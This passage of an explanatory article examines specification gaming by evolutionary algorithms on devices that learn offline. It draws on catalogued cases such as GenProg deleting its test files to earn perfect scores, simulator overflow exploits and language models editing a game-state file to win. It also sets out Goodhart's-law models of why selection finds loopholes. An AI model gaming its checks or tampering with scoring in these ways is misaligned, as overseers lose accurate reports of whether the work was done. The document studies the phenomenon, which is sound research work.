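# Specification gaming by evolved controllers on devices that learn offline: what the catalogues of digital evolution predict

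## Evolved controllers and devices that learn without a server

A controller is the program or neural network that turns a device's sensor readings into actions. On a small wheeled robot, it might take in eight distance readings and output a speed for each wheel. Engineers normally write or train the controller before the device ships, and the device then runs it unchanged or downloads a newer one from a server. Since the late 1990s, a fairly small group of researchers has worked on devices that keep improving their own controllers after delivery, by trial and error and without a server. This work is aimed at edge devices (computers located where the data is collected, such as robots, drones and sensor nodes), and it usually uses evolutionary algorithms.

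An evolutionary algorithm tries many candidates, keeps those that score best, and makes new candidates by copying them with random changes. It can find good controllers that no engineer would have written, but it can also reach high scores in ways that no engineer wanted. Published catalogues record many of these unwanted solutions. Somebody usually notices them in a laboratory, but nobody is nearby to notice when a device evolves its controller alone in a field or a mine. The catalogues therefore matter for such devices, though hardly any exist yet.

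### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Suppose a robot has to learn to drive across rough ground. The algorithm starts with a population of, say, 150 controllers with random settings. It loads the first one and lets the robot drive for thirty seconds. This run is called a trial, and it produces a single score, in this case the number of metres covered. Researchers call the score fitness in evolutionary computing and reward in reinforcement learning. The algorithm then tests the other controllers one at a time in the same way.

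The algorithm then selects the highest-scoring controllers as parents. In the simulations of *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), which also used a population of 150, the 15 best became parents and the two best survived into the next round. The algorithm fills the empty places with offspring, combining settings from two parents (crossover) and changing some of them at random (mutation). Most mutations make a controller worse or have no effect. A few raise the score, and these spread because high scorers leave more offspring. The next generation then begins with a new round of trials.

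The task enters this loop only through the score. Samajdar, Mannan and colleagues (2018) designed *GeneSys*, a chip that evolves neural networks. They ran the same code on every task they tried and changed only the formula for the score. They rightly counted this as robustness, since an engineer can evolve a controller that walks without having a theory of walking. It also means that anything the formula leaves out has no influence on which controllers survive.

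### NEAT

In the simplest version of the method, a person fixes the shape of the neural network and evolution adjusts the numbers in it. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolves both. A neural network consists of nodes, which add up incoming signals and pass on a result, and connections, each with a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal it carries. NEAT stores each node and connection as a separate gene, and the full list of a network's genes is its genome.

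In the first generation, each network's inputs connect directly to its outputs. Mutation can then change a weight, or add or delete a connection or node. In the GeneSys hardware, adding a node means replacing a connection with a new node and two connections. The probabilities of these changes differ widely. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) simulated four-legged robots that breed when they meet. They set the chance of changing a weight at 0.8, of adding a connection at 0.05 and of adding a node at 0.03. With settings like these, the weights change often while the wiring grows slowly.

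Variable wiring makes crossover harder, since two parents may have different sets of genes. NEAT numbers each new gene when it first appears, so it can line up the parents' matching genes before choosing which parent's version to pass on. New wiring also tends to lower the score at first, because its weights are still arbitrary, and plain selection would eliminate it before it could prove useful. NEAT therefore groups genomes with similar wiring into species, and each genome competes mainly within its own species, which protects a new design for some generations.

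### Why engineers proposed evolution for small devices

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. This requires right answers, usually from data that people have labelled, and a network whose wiring somebody has already chosen. It also requires memory, because the program must store every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches them. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network from rewards, needs no labels but still uses the backward pass. It often adds a replay memory, a store of past experience that the program trains on repeatedly.

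Evolution needs less memory than deep reinforcement learning because each candidate network only has to run forward and receive a score, and the algorithm can erase the parents once their offspring exist. Samajdar and colleagues, who aimed their design at robots and drones with little or no connection to the cloud, reported that a whole generation of 150 networks for Atari games fitted in less than 1 MB. A deep Q-network, a standard deep reinforcement learner, needed about 50 MB for a replay memory of only 100 entries, and another 4 MB for its weights and intermediate results.

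The comparison somewhat favours evolution. The deep Q-network was a convolutional network, the type that engineers use for images, whereas the evolved networks read the game's 128 bytes of working memory, and part of the fifty-fold gap probably comes from that difference in input. Still, a learner that fits in a megabyte can run entirely on a small chip. Samajdar and colleagues designed one that had 1.5 MB of on-chip memory, separate blocks of circuits for breeding and running networks, and a power draw below one watt. Without a finished chip or a robot, they estimated its energy use from logs of software runs and got an advantage of two to five orders of magnitude over ordinary processors and graphics chips.

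The tasks came from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated benchmarks that includes balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and playing Atari games. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley to the top of a hill. Some runs solved it by generation 8 and others took until generation 160. At 150 candidates per generation, that is between 1,200 and 24,000 trials for a problem with two input numbers and three possible actions. A simulator can run these trials quickly, but Samajdar and colleagues acknowledged that real surroundings would respond much more slowly. They saw this as a chance to save power, since the chip could shut down parts of itself while it waited.

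Three members of the team, Mannan, Samajdar and Krishna (2020), then tried the idea on hardware that anyone can buy. *CLAN* linked fifteen Raspberry Pi computers, which cost about $40 each, over a local WiFi network and ran NEAT across them with no server. For use in the field, they propose shipping the devices with a controller that already works and having each device keep scoring it. If the score fell below a threshold, perhaps because a robot that learned to walk on a road had reached sand, the devices would start evolving again until a new controller reached the desired score.

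The experiments instead tested whether the Pis could handle the computation. The tasks were simulated here too (the cart and pole, Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and three Atari games), and the team reported no run in which a change of surroundings triggered the threshold. When one central Pi sorted the whole population into species, sending genomes over the WiFi cancelled out the gains from sharing the work. The team therefore let each Pi keep and breed its own small clan, which cut communication from about half of the running time to 22% in one Atari test, but Lunar Lander took more generations as the number of clans grew. On the larger tasks, six Pis matched the main processor of a $600 embedded board and fifteen matched that of a $1,500 desktop machine, though the graphics chips in both still outperformed the Pis. By 2020, computing power was no longer the main obstacle for networks this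 small.

### One device alone, or several that exchange controllers

A Raspberry Pi can run many simulated cars, but a physical robot has only one body, so it must test candidate controllers one after another. This is called on-board evolution when the whole process runs on that one device. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) calls it "encapsulated" and excludes it from its review, which covers evolution distributed across a group of robots.

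In embodied evolution, several robots share the search and pass controllers to one another. Each robot runs one controller at a time and tracks how well it performs. When two robots come within communication range, they exchange genomes and store what they receive. When the current controller runs out of time or uses up a notional energy budget, the robot picks parents from its store, makes a mutated offspring and hands control to it. No central authority ranks the population or decides which controllers breed.

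Bredeche and colleagues point out that sharing the search lets trials run in parallel and spares each robot some of the wear from running bad controllers. A lone device must run every bad candidate itself. Both arrangements develop controllers on the real machine, so they avoid the reality gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the real device. A GeneSys chip inside a drone would do on-board evolution. CLAN fits neither description, because its Raspberry Pis had a central coordinator and no robot bodies.

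### Specification gaming

The intended task is what the designer wants done, and the score is a number that stands in for it. Lunar Lander, one of the CLAN benchmarks, shows how improvised such a number can be. The simulated craft earns 100 to 140 points for coming down to the pad, 100 for landing and 10 for each leg that touches the ground. It loses 100 for a crash and 0.3 for every frame in which the main engine fires. The designer rewards leg contacts only because they are a convenient sign of a satisfactory landing.

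Specification gaming is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a robot that weeds between rows of lettuce might evolve its controller on board. It cannot count dead weeds, so the designer scores each trial by how long the cutter motor draws a heavy current, as it does when the blade meets a stem. One mutated controller holds the blade in the soil for the whole trial. The motor draws a heavy current throughout, so this controller gets the highest score so far while leaving the weeds standing, and most of the next generation descends from it.

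A loophole is the set of all behaviours that score high but leave the task undone. In the lettuce field, pressing the blade against a stone would be one of these behaviours. Nothing has malfunctioned in such a case, and a relearning threshold like CLAN's would never trip, because the score has gone up. IEEE's *Evolutionary Robotics*, an undated overview of the field, describes this problem as common. According to the overview, scores based on a single measure, such as distance travelled, often lead to degenerate solutions, and a robot may evolve to exploit a physical quirk of its simulator.

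### What learns on the device in 2025 and 2026

Devices that learn without a server are already on sale. ROHM's *Complete standalone solution for sensor data* (2025) describes a microcontroller that the Japanese chipmaker was then mass-producing. The chip learns what normal sensor signals look like on the particular machine it monitors. Its three-layer network practises compressing and reconstructing readings from, for example, a fan motor. Once it does this well, a poor reconstruction is a sign that the motor is behaving abnormally. ROHM's launch document (2025) gives a power draw of about 40 milliwatts and lists robots among the applications on its roadmap. But the network only measures how unusual the readings are and doesn't choose actions, so an error means a missed fault or a false alarm.

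Research prototypes handle harder learning problems. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) describes a system for battery-powered devices that recognises objects in images and splits its learning between day and night. By day, the device keeps a running average for each class of object and shifts it slightly with each labelled example, without a backward pass. At night, a "smart charger" with mains power and more memory retrains part of the network by backpropagation on a compressed store of past examples. A version on a reprogrammable chip reached 78.6% accuracy on a benchmark of fifty objects. Another chip, *Clo-HDnn* (2025), learns continually by hyperdimensional computing, which represents each class as a very long vector and compares new inputs with it. Neither system uses evolution or controls a machine.

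An armband from PULP Platform, a research project on low-power chips, comes closer to a controller that improves itself. It reads muscle signals to move a cursor. When the cursor moves toward the target, the program uses the direction it predicted as the correct label. When the cursor moves away, the program splits the label between the two directions that could have been right. The armband's chip then trains on these labels by full backpropagation.

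That weakens part of the engineering case from 2018, which assumed that a small device could not run backpropagation. Guedes and colleagues still consider it prohibitive on the battery-powered device itself, which is why they use the charger. But the armband can run it, and so could the earlier low-power system that they compare theirs with, though that system's more accurate version had to stream a 98 MB buffer from external memory at every learning step. Evolution is still appealing where a device cannot make labels and nobody knows what network the task needs, but this is a narrower set of cases than before. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on microcontrollers, includes on-device, online, continual and transfer learning among its search terms but not evolution, so it does not show that such work is absent.

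In most work on evolving robots to date, evolution takes place primarily in simulation, according to *Progress and Prospects of Evolutionary Robotics*, a journal's call for papers. Peterson and colleagues kept their robots in a simulated square 25 metres across and had trouble sustaining the population. In one set of 192 runs, every population either died out or grew past the set limit. *Real Robot Reproduction* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, offers a proof of concept for evolution in the real world. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, from the same university, identifies sample efficiency (getting results from few trials) as a key prerequisite.

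Embodied evolution has used physical robots since its first experiments, but Bredeche and colleagues judged that the tasks it had solved by 2018, such as navigation, surveillance and foraging, were of limited interest because they were so simple. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) still lists swarms that evolve together as future research, and adds that verification will have to cover the whole swarm, since a local change could make all of it unsafe.

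No company appears to sell a device that evolves its own controller after delivery, although a military or industrial user could run one without announcing it. With no deployed devices available to study, any account of how they would go wrong is a forecast that has to draw on simulations, laboratory robots and the mathematics of search.

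## What the catalogues record and what they can show

Two catalogues from 2018 record specification gaming by evolutionary algorithms and other learning programs. They share much of their material.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues compiled the first catalogue, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by writing to the mailing lists of people who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors, so most of the stories come from the people who ran the experiments. They published the final version in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

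The article collects surprises of all kinds, and specification gaming is only one of them. It sorts the anecdotes into four groups. In "misspecified fitness functions", the score measured something other than what the designer wanted. In "unintended debugging", candidates benefited from a bug that nobody knew about. The third group contains solutions that did the task in a way nobody had foreseen. The fourth contains results that resemble something in nature, such as the parasites that appeared in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Nearly all the gaming is in the first two groups, which take up 11 of the article's 27 headings.

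Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the second catalogue by merging several older lists into one spreadsheet, to which anyone can submit a case. In her post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she limits entries to behaviour that literally satisfies the objective, doesn't solve the designer's problem, and is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. The spreadsheet opened with 30 entries. Two years later, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the number at around 60 in *Specification gaming*. A copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. An undated, reworked version titled *Goal Misgeneralisation* has 69, seven of them about language models.

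About 27 of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy concern evolution, and most of the others concern reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 27 describe cases that Lehman and colleagues also report, so the spreadsheet adds only ten evolutionary cases to theirs. Its sources are also more mixed than theirs. Many entries come from scientific papers, but one comes from a tweet, another from a YouTube video and a third from a comment on the forum Hacker News.

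The cases are still in use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents several of Krakovna's as the early examples of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming in machine learning.

### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, built from connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. To get creatures that could travel over land, he scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but got tall, stiff bodies that fell over. Falling turned a tall body's potential energy into speed, and in only ten seconds one good fall was enough for a high score. Some creatures added a somersault, which kept their speed up for longer. Sims prevented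 this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and two successive definitions of jumping did not work. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, which scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

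Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This excluded the tower, whose bottom block never leaves the floor. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so its foot swung up as its head came down. This raised the block that had started lowest far off the ground without a jump.

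The same thing happened outside robotics with GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution. GenProg scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

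In another experiment, the score compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, though the programs were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave every candidate in the population full marks because it had nothing left to compare against. A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours.

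Of these cases, only the file deletion broke the test itself; the empty list met the test as written. The deletion was possible because the candidates ran on the same machine as the scoring code. A robot that evolves its controller on board has the same arrangement, so this case matters for small devices.

Some scores are correct in what they measure but omit a requirement that experts would never think to write down. A team designing optical lenses evolved a system that beat the best known designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own energy model as the score. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.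 Marc Schoenauer's team tried to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, using a standard criterion from geology. The high-scoring answers were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that an expert dismissed at a glance.

### A pattern in the test

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without forgetting what they already know. Each network met a series of edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. In each generation, the researchers randomly chose which objects were safe, so no network could inherit the answers and each had to learn them during its own lifetime.

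High-scoring networks evolved with almost no connections. They ignored most of their sensor input but still ate the right things. The researchers eventually traced this to the order of presentation, which always alternated between food and poison. A network could be right every time by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward, without any information about the object in front of it. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

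The designers had set a fair task but presented it on a schedule that revealed the answers. In another case, simulated organisms came to behave differently in a test chamber because its inputs never varied. Such regularities can arise without careless programming. A robot that always runs its trials at the same hour, or starts each one from the same charging dock, gives its controllers a similar pattern to rely on.

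Krakovna's list describes this case as networks that classified mushrooms from images. Lehman and colleagues, who include Ellefsen and both of his co-authors, mention mushrooms only as an example of a poisonous object, and the networks had to learn from experience what was safe. The entry is still right about the order, but the spreadsheet's one-line summaries are a poor guide to what an experiment was for.

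### Errors in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without overstressing the hook, the cable or the pilot, so the score rewarded low forces. Feldt expected a long search, but he had nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

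The evolved controllers were braking with enormous force. The simulator stored the force as a number with a maximum size, and larger values rolled over to zero, as on a car's odometer. It therefore calculated no stress and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, these would have been among the worst solutions. Feldt found the error because the problem had been suspiciously easy to solve. He first looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator's physics.

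The soft robots evolved by Nick Cheney and his colleagues exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. A simulator advances in small time steps, and shorter steps are more accurate but take more computing. Cheney's simulator set the step length from the number of cells in the robot's body, on the assumption that small bodies are stable and can tolerate longer steps. Robots evolved with only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps for them. Their lowest cells could then pass below the ground between one step and the next, before the program registered a collision. The program pushed the cells out again with a strong upward force, which gave the robot energy without any work on its part. By repeating this cycle, the robot vibrated quickly across the floor. The team needed three changes to stop it: more damping on contact with the ground, a larger minimum body and a different rule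 for the step length.

Other simulators had similar gaps. Sims's simulator calculated motion step by step with a simple method that became inaccurate at high speeds. His swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water. His jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a faulty collision routine that threw them into the air. In the video game *NERO*, evolved robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls.

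A team at the University of Freiburg evolved networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and one network found a bug that players had missed for decades. After it completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, the game did not advance to the second. The platforms began to blink, and the player gained points rapidly while hopping about almost aimlessly. The on-screen counter could show no more than 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly, and the record score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Programmers who had worked on the original game did not know about the bug, though their version was different from the one the network played.

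In a second Q\*bert exploit, the player repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the edge with it and collects points for the kill. Lehman and colleagues write that this works because the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, whereas according to Krakovna's list, the kill earns enough points for an extra life.

The real world has no simulator bugs, so these cases may not carry over to field robots. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug is incidental and that the real fault is an assumption the designer made without noticing. For example, the designers of a system for optimising traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes. This reply works for Feldt's aircraft, because a device that calculates its score on its own processor could make the same arithmetical error. It is less convincing for Cheney's robots, because real soil has no step length and a real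 robot cannot draw energy from being inside it.

### Surprising solutions that did the task

Many of the 32 anecdotes don't involve gaming. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for leaving it. The organisms could sense the trail beneath them and its turns but not its end, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. It did what the researchers asked, at least on that trail. Babak Hodjat suspected an error when his system solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed too few rules. He tested the solution on every possible input, and it was correct each time.

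Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have different gaits in reserve in case it broke a leg. They used an algorithm that searches for the fastest gait in each of many categories, defined by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. One category required that no foot ever touch the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. The simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. A robot with damaged feet could use this gait, so it suited the team's purpose even though it looks like a cheat.

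Elbow-walking and Krcah's toppling pole both scored high, but only one was what the designer wanted. Telling them apart requires knowing the designer's intention, which can be vague. In an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled its gripper, expecting clumsy pushing. The arm learned to hit the box so that it forced the fingers open and wedged between them, and could then carry the box almost anywhere. Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging, while Krakovna lists it as specification gaming, because the researchers had meant to rule out gripping. If the gripper had jammed in the field, the robot's owner would consider the same behaviour a repair.

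Krakovna and colleagues concede that gaming and welcome novelty lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. They add that a loophole doesn't matter to someone who uses a game only to compare learning algorithms. By that standard, the million points in Q\*bert are a success. The distinction is usually easier to make for a deployed device, because the owner bought it for a particular purpose. Still, any count of gaming cases depends on how the person counting makes that distinction.

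### Three cases on physical hardware

A forecast about robots in the field would ideally draw on systems that evolved on real hardware. Only three of the 32 anecdotes describe such systems: Adrian Thompson's circuit, the light-seeking robots of Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, and the signalling robots of Sara Mitri and colleagues, who used both real and simulated machines. Cully's walking robot was physical, but its gaits evolved beforehand in simulation. One of Peter Bentley's evolved tables was built and used for nearly two decades, but only after the evolution had ended.

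| Group in the article | Headings | Cases that evolved on physical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | 0 |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | 0 |
| Exceeded expectations | 8 | 3 (Thompson's circuit, the light-seeking robots, the signalling robots) |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 0 |

The article classes all three as valid solutions. By that classification, it contains no case in which a physical robot or circuit earned a high score without doing its task. Krakovna's list has a few candidates, including a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned by reinforcement learning.

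Most evolution of robots takes place in simulation, so most anecdotes would come from simulation even if gaming were equally common on hardware. Nobody has counted the experiments of each kind, and without those counts, three out of 32 doesn't show that hardware protects against gaming.

### Why the lists give no rate

Without such a count, the catalogues can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. One well-documented case would be enough to prove that it happens, and there are dozens, from different laboratories and several decades. The researchers it surprised were experts, often the inventors of the method they were using. But contributors sent in these stories because they were striking, and they had little reason to report a robot that evolved to walk as intended.

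A little arithmetic shows how wide this leaves the possibilities. Suppose that researchers have carried out *N* projects with evolutionary algorithms, that a share *s* of the projects produced a surprise of the sort in the article, and that a share *c* of those surprises ended up in print there. If each project counts once, then

*N* × *s* × *c* = 32.

The only known number in this equation is 32. The table uses invented values for the others, and every row gives exactly 32 anecdotes.

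| Projects carried out (*N*) | Surprises for each one printed (1/*c*) | Surprises in total | Share of projects with a surprise (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.032% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 320 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3,200 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 800 | 80% |

The highest rate is 2,500 times the lowest. Specification gaming would be rarer than the rate in each row, because the surprises counted include some that are not gaming, such as the step-counter and the elbow-walker.

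The difference would matter a great deal to a robot's owner. Suppose a robot searches for a new controller once a month for five years, and each of the 60 searches independently has the same chance of ending in gaming. The chance of gaming at least once in those five years is about 2% if the chance per search is 0.032%, and about 86% if it is 3.2%.

Lehman and colleagues believe that the true rate is high because most cases never reach print. They give three reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result is usually irrelevant to the research question or gets in its way. And by convention, researchers report only the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed scores that came before it. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers all know about the phenomenon, but a newcomer would hardly learn of it from the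 literature. They call the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners".

This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from more than 50 people who do the work. It also makes the top row of the table hard to believe. That row assumes that every surprise got into the article, but the organisers had 90 submissions for 32 places. Counting unreported failures would raise the number of failures, but calculating a rate also requires the number of uneventful runs, which are reported even less often. Lehman and colleagues seem aware of this, since they suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter such surprises.

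The individual stories provide somewhat better evidence. Sims's project is not on record merely because it went wrong, since his creatures became famous for how they walked and swam. Yet he met at least three separate exploits: the falling, the twitching and the self-collision. GenProg, a serious tool for repairing software, also had three. Krcah and Punch each closed one loophole and immediately met another. Some of this is again selection, because projects with several mishaps make better stories. But it does suggest that a score with one loophole often has more, and that the search for loopholes should continue after the first repair.

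Measuring a rate requires running an experiment many times under fixed conditions and counting every run. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) reports such an experiment on language models, which are very different from evolved controllers but cheap to run repeatedly. The models played a board game whose position was stored in a text file that they could edit. With the same model and game throughout, OpenAI's o3-mini gamed the task in 80% of runs when the instructions encouraged creativity, in 6% under another wording and in none when the prompt gave no such encouragement. MIRI reports mixed results even on whether more capable models game more often. A single rate for "evolution" would probably tell us little, since it would average over scores, tasks and search lengths that have almost nothing in common.

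The catalogues also leave out every case that nobody noticed. If Feldt had expected his problem to be easy, he might have published the aircraft brake as a success.

### The argument in six premises

Without knowing how often evolved controllers game their scores in the laboratory, we can't infer how often they will in the field. We can still argue from the mechanism that some devices that evolve their own controllers will come to score well without doing their task, and will stay that way long enough to matter. This conclusion holds only if six things are true.

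1. Selection favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the task gets done. Every gaming case in the catalogues is an instance of this.

2. The score of a deployed device has loopholes. The catalogues show loopholes in scores that competent people wrote for simulated creatures and software. The weeding robot that earns points by holding its blade in the soil is an invented example.

3. The device's search is large enough to reach them. Feldt's overflow turned up almost immediately, but simulators can run thousands of trials in the time a lone robot needs for a few.

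4. Real physics and field conditions do not remove the loopholes. A robot cannot sink through real ground, and weather and wear may spoil other tricks that depend on everything staying the same.

5. The specified score is what selection acts on. In some systems controllers also spread because they copy themselves well or survive mutation, whatever their score. A device could then fail in ways that have little to do with loopholes in the score.

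6. Nobody notices and repairs the fault in time. In the catalogues somebody always noticed, often by watching the creature move or because a result looked too good. A device alone in a field has no such observer unless its designers provide a substitute.

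## Why selection finds loopholes and how much searching a device can do

Premise 1, that selection favours whatever raises the score, follows from how the algorithm works. It is less obvious how much of a winning score reflects performance on the task, and whether a longer search helps or hurts. Premise 3 depends on how many trials a device can run. Two simple models with invented settings illustrate these points.

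The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The winner's score is too high

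Suppose that each controller has a true value *T*, which is how well it does the intended task, and that its score *S* is the true value plus an error *E*:

*S* = *T* + *E*.

Let *T* and *E* be independent and normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), each with an average of zero. A high score can then come from a good controller, a favourable error or some of both. On average, the two parts share the credit in proportion to their variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread):

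expected *T* for a given *S* = *S* × var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)).

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. This also follows from symmetry, because *T* and *E* are then interchangeable and each supplies half of the total on average. A controller's true value does not depend on the other controllers' scores, so the rule also holds for the top scorer.

Suppose the algorithm tests 1,000 controllers and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 averages 3.24, by a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.414 and the top score averages about 4.6. On average, half of that, 2.3, is true value and the other half is error. If the scores had no error, the chosen controller's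 true value would average 3.24. The algorithm's choice is still much better than a random controller, whose true value averages zero.

A noisier score makes the winner look better and perform worse. If the error's variance is 4, the top score rises to about 7.2, but the winner's true value falls to about 1.4, a fifth of its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this kind of disappointment *The Optimizer's Curse*. It appears even in a search of three equally good controllers, where errors of standard deviation 1 make the winner's score too high by 0.85 on average.

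Longer searches bring diminishing returns. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln *n*) as a simple upper limit on the average largest of *n* draws. With both variances back at 1, the top score rises from about 3.7 in a single generation of 150 controllers to 8.1 among a hundred million, while the true value rises from 1.9 to 4.0. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a larger optimisation budget widens the gap between score and goal that the search exploits. The gap widens here too, but the controller also keeps getting better at its task.

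### Lucky trials and lasting loopholes

The error may be luck, such as a tailwind or a smooth patch of ground that raises the score in one trial and is gone by the next. If all of the error is luck, the winner averages 4.6 on its first trial but 2.3 on its second, so a repeat trial exposes it. The error may also come from a fault in the score itself, as with the controller that holds the weeding robot's blade in the soil. That controller averages 4.6 again on later trials, so repeating the trial makes the loophole look like a reliable success.

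*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a related distinction between a "regressional" effect, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, and an "extremal" one, in which selection reaches conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low whenever the wind is stronger than the gauge was designed to measure, and readings from ordinary days would not reveal the error.

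They add two more kinds. In "causal" Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who improves students' grades by changing them. The weeding robot does this when it drives up its own motor current. "Adversarial" Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this kind aside because the language models it studied were not capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose. An evolved network with a few dozen connections is even less capable of doing so.

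*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the model above, the correction is to halve every score. The owner then knows what to expect from the winner, but the ranking is unchanged, so the algorithm still picks the same controller. Calculating such a correction for an extremal effect requires data from the conditions where the relationship fails.

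### When more selection does harm

The result that harder selection always helps to some extent depends on the errors being normally distributed. Under a normal distribution, an error six or more standard deviations from the average in the favourable direction occurs about once in a billion draws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the equation *S* = *T* + *E* but replaced the normal distribution with a power law, which makes very large errors much more common.

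In one case from *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets harder, the expected true value of the selected candidates first rises and then drops sharply, until they are no better than candidates picked at random. This happens because only an enormous error can produce an enormous score, and whether the true value is 0.2 or 0.9 makes almost no difference to a score that large. The paper uses "catastrophic" for this kind of outcome, in which the optimisation achieves nothing, rather than for unlimited damage.

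El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough rule for power-law errors. If the score and the goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, an algorithm that keeps 15 of 150 controllers as parents would need a correlation of about 0.995, and it selects again in every generation. Few hand-written scores for a robot are likely to correlate that well with the task. But the rule doesn't apply to normally distributed errors, and if the true values have a much heavier tail than the errors, the score remains an excellent guide however strict the selection is.

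Their simulation of a recommender system shows how small the underlying mistake can be. The system had one adjustable number, and its score was correct except for a wrong value for how quickly users become addicted. Over 100,000 random settings, the score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a true value of 56,539, but the setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986.

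Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is seldom right for specification gaming. A robot cannot weed while it holds its blade in the soil, so its errors are largest when its work is worst. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives a case in which large errors accompany low true values. In that case, maximising the score drives the true value to its minimum.

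Premise 1 therefore holds, but the effect it describes does little harm by itself. If the score is merely noisy, selection picks a controller that is overrated but still fairly good. Serious harm requires scoring errors that are large, persistent and possible for the search to find.

### How many trials a device can run

The second model treats a loophole as a prize in a lottery. Each new candidate has a chance *q* of falling into it, independently of the others. The chance that *n* candidates all miss is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one hit is

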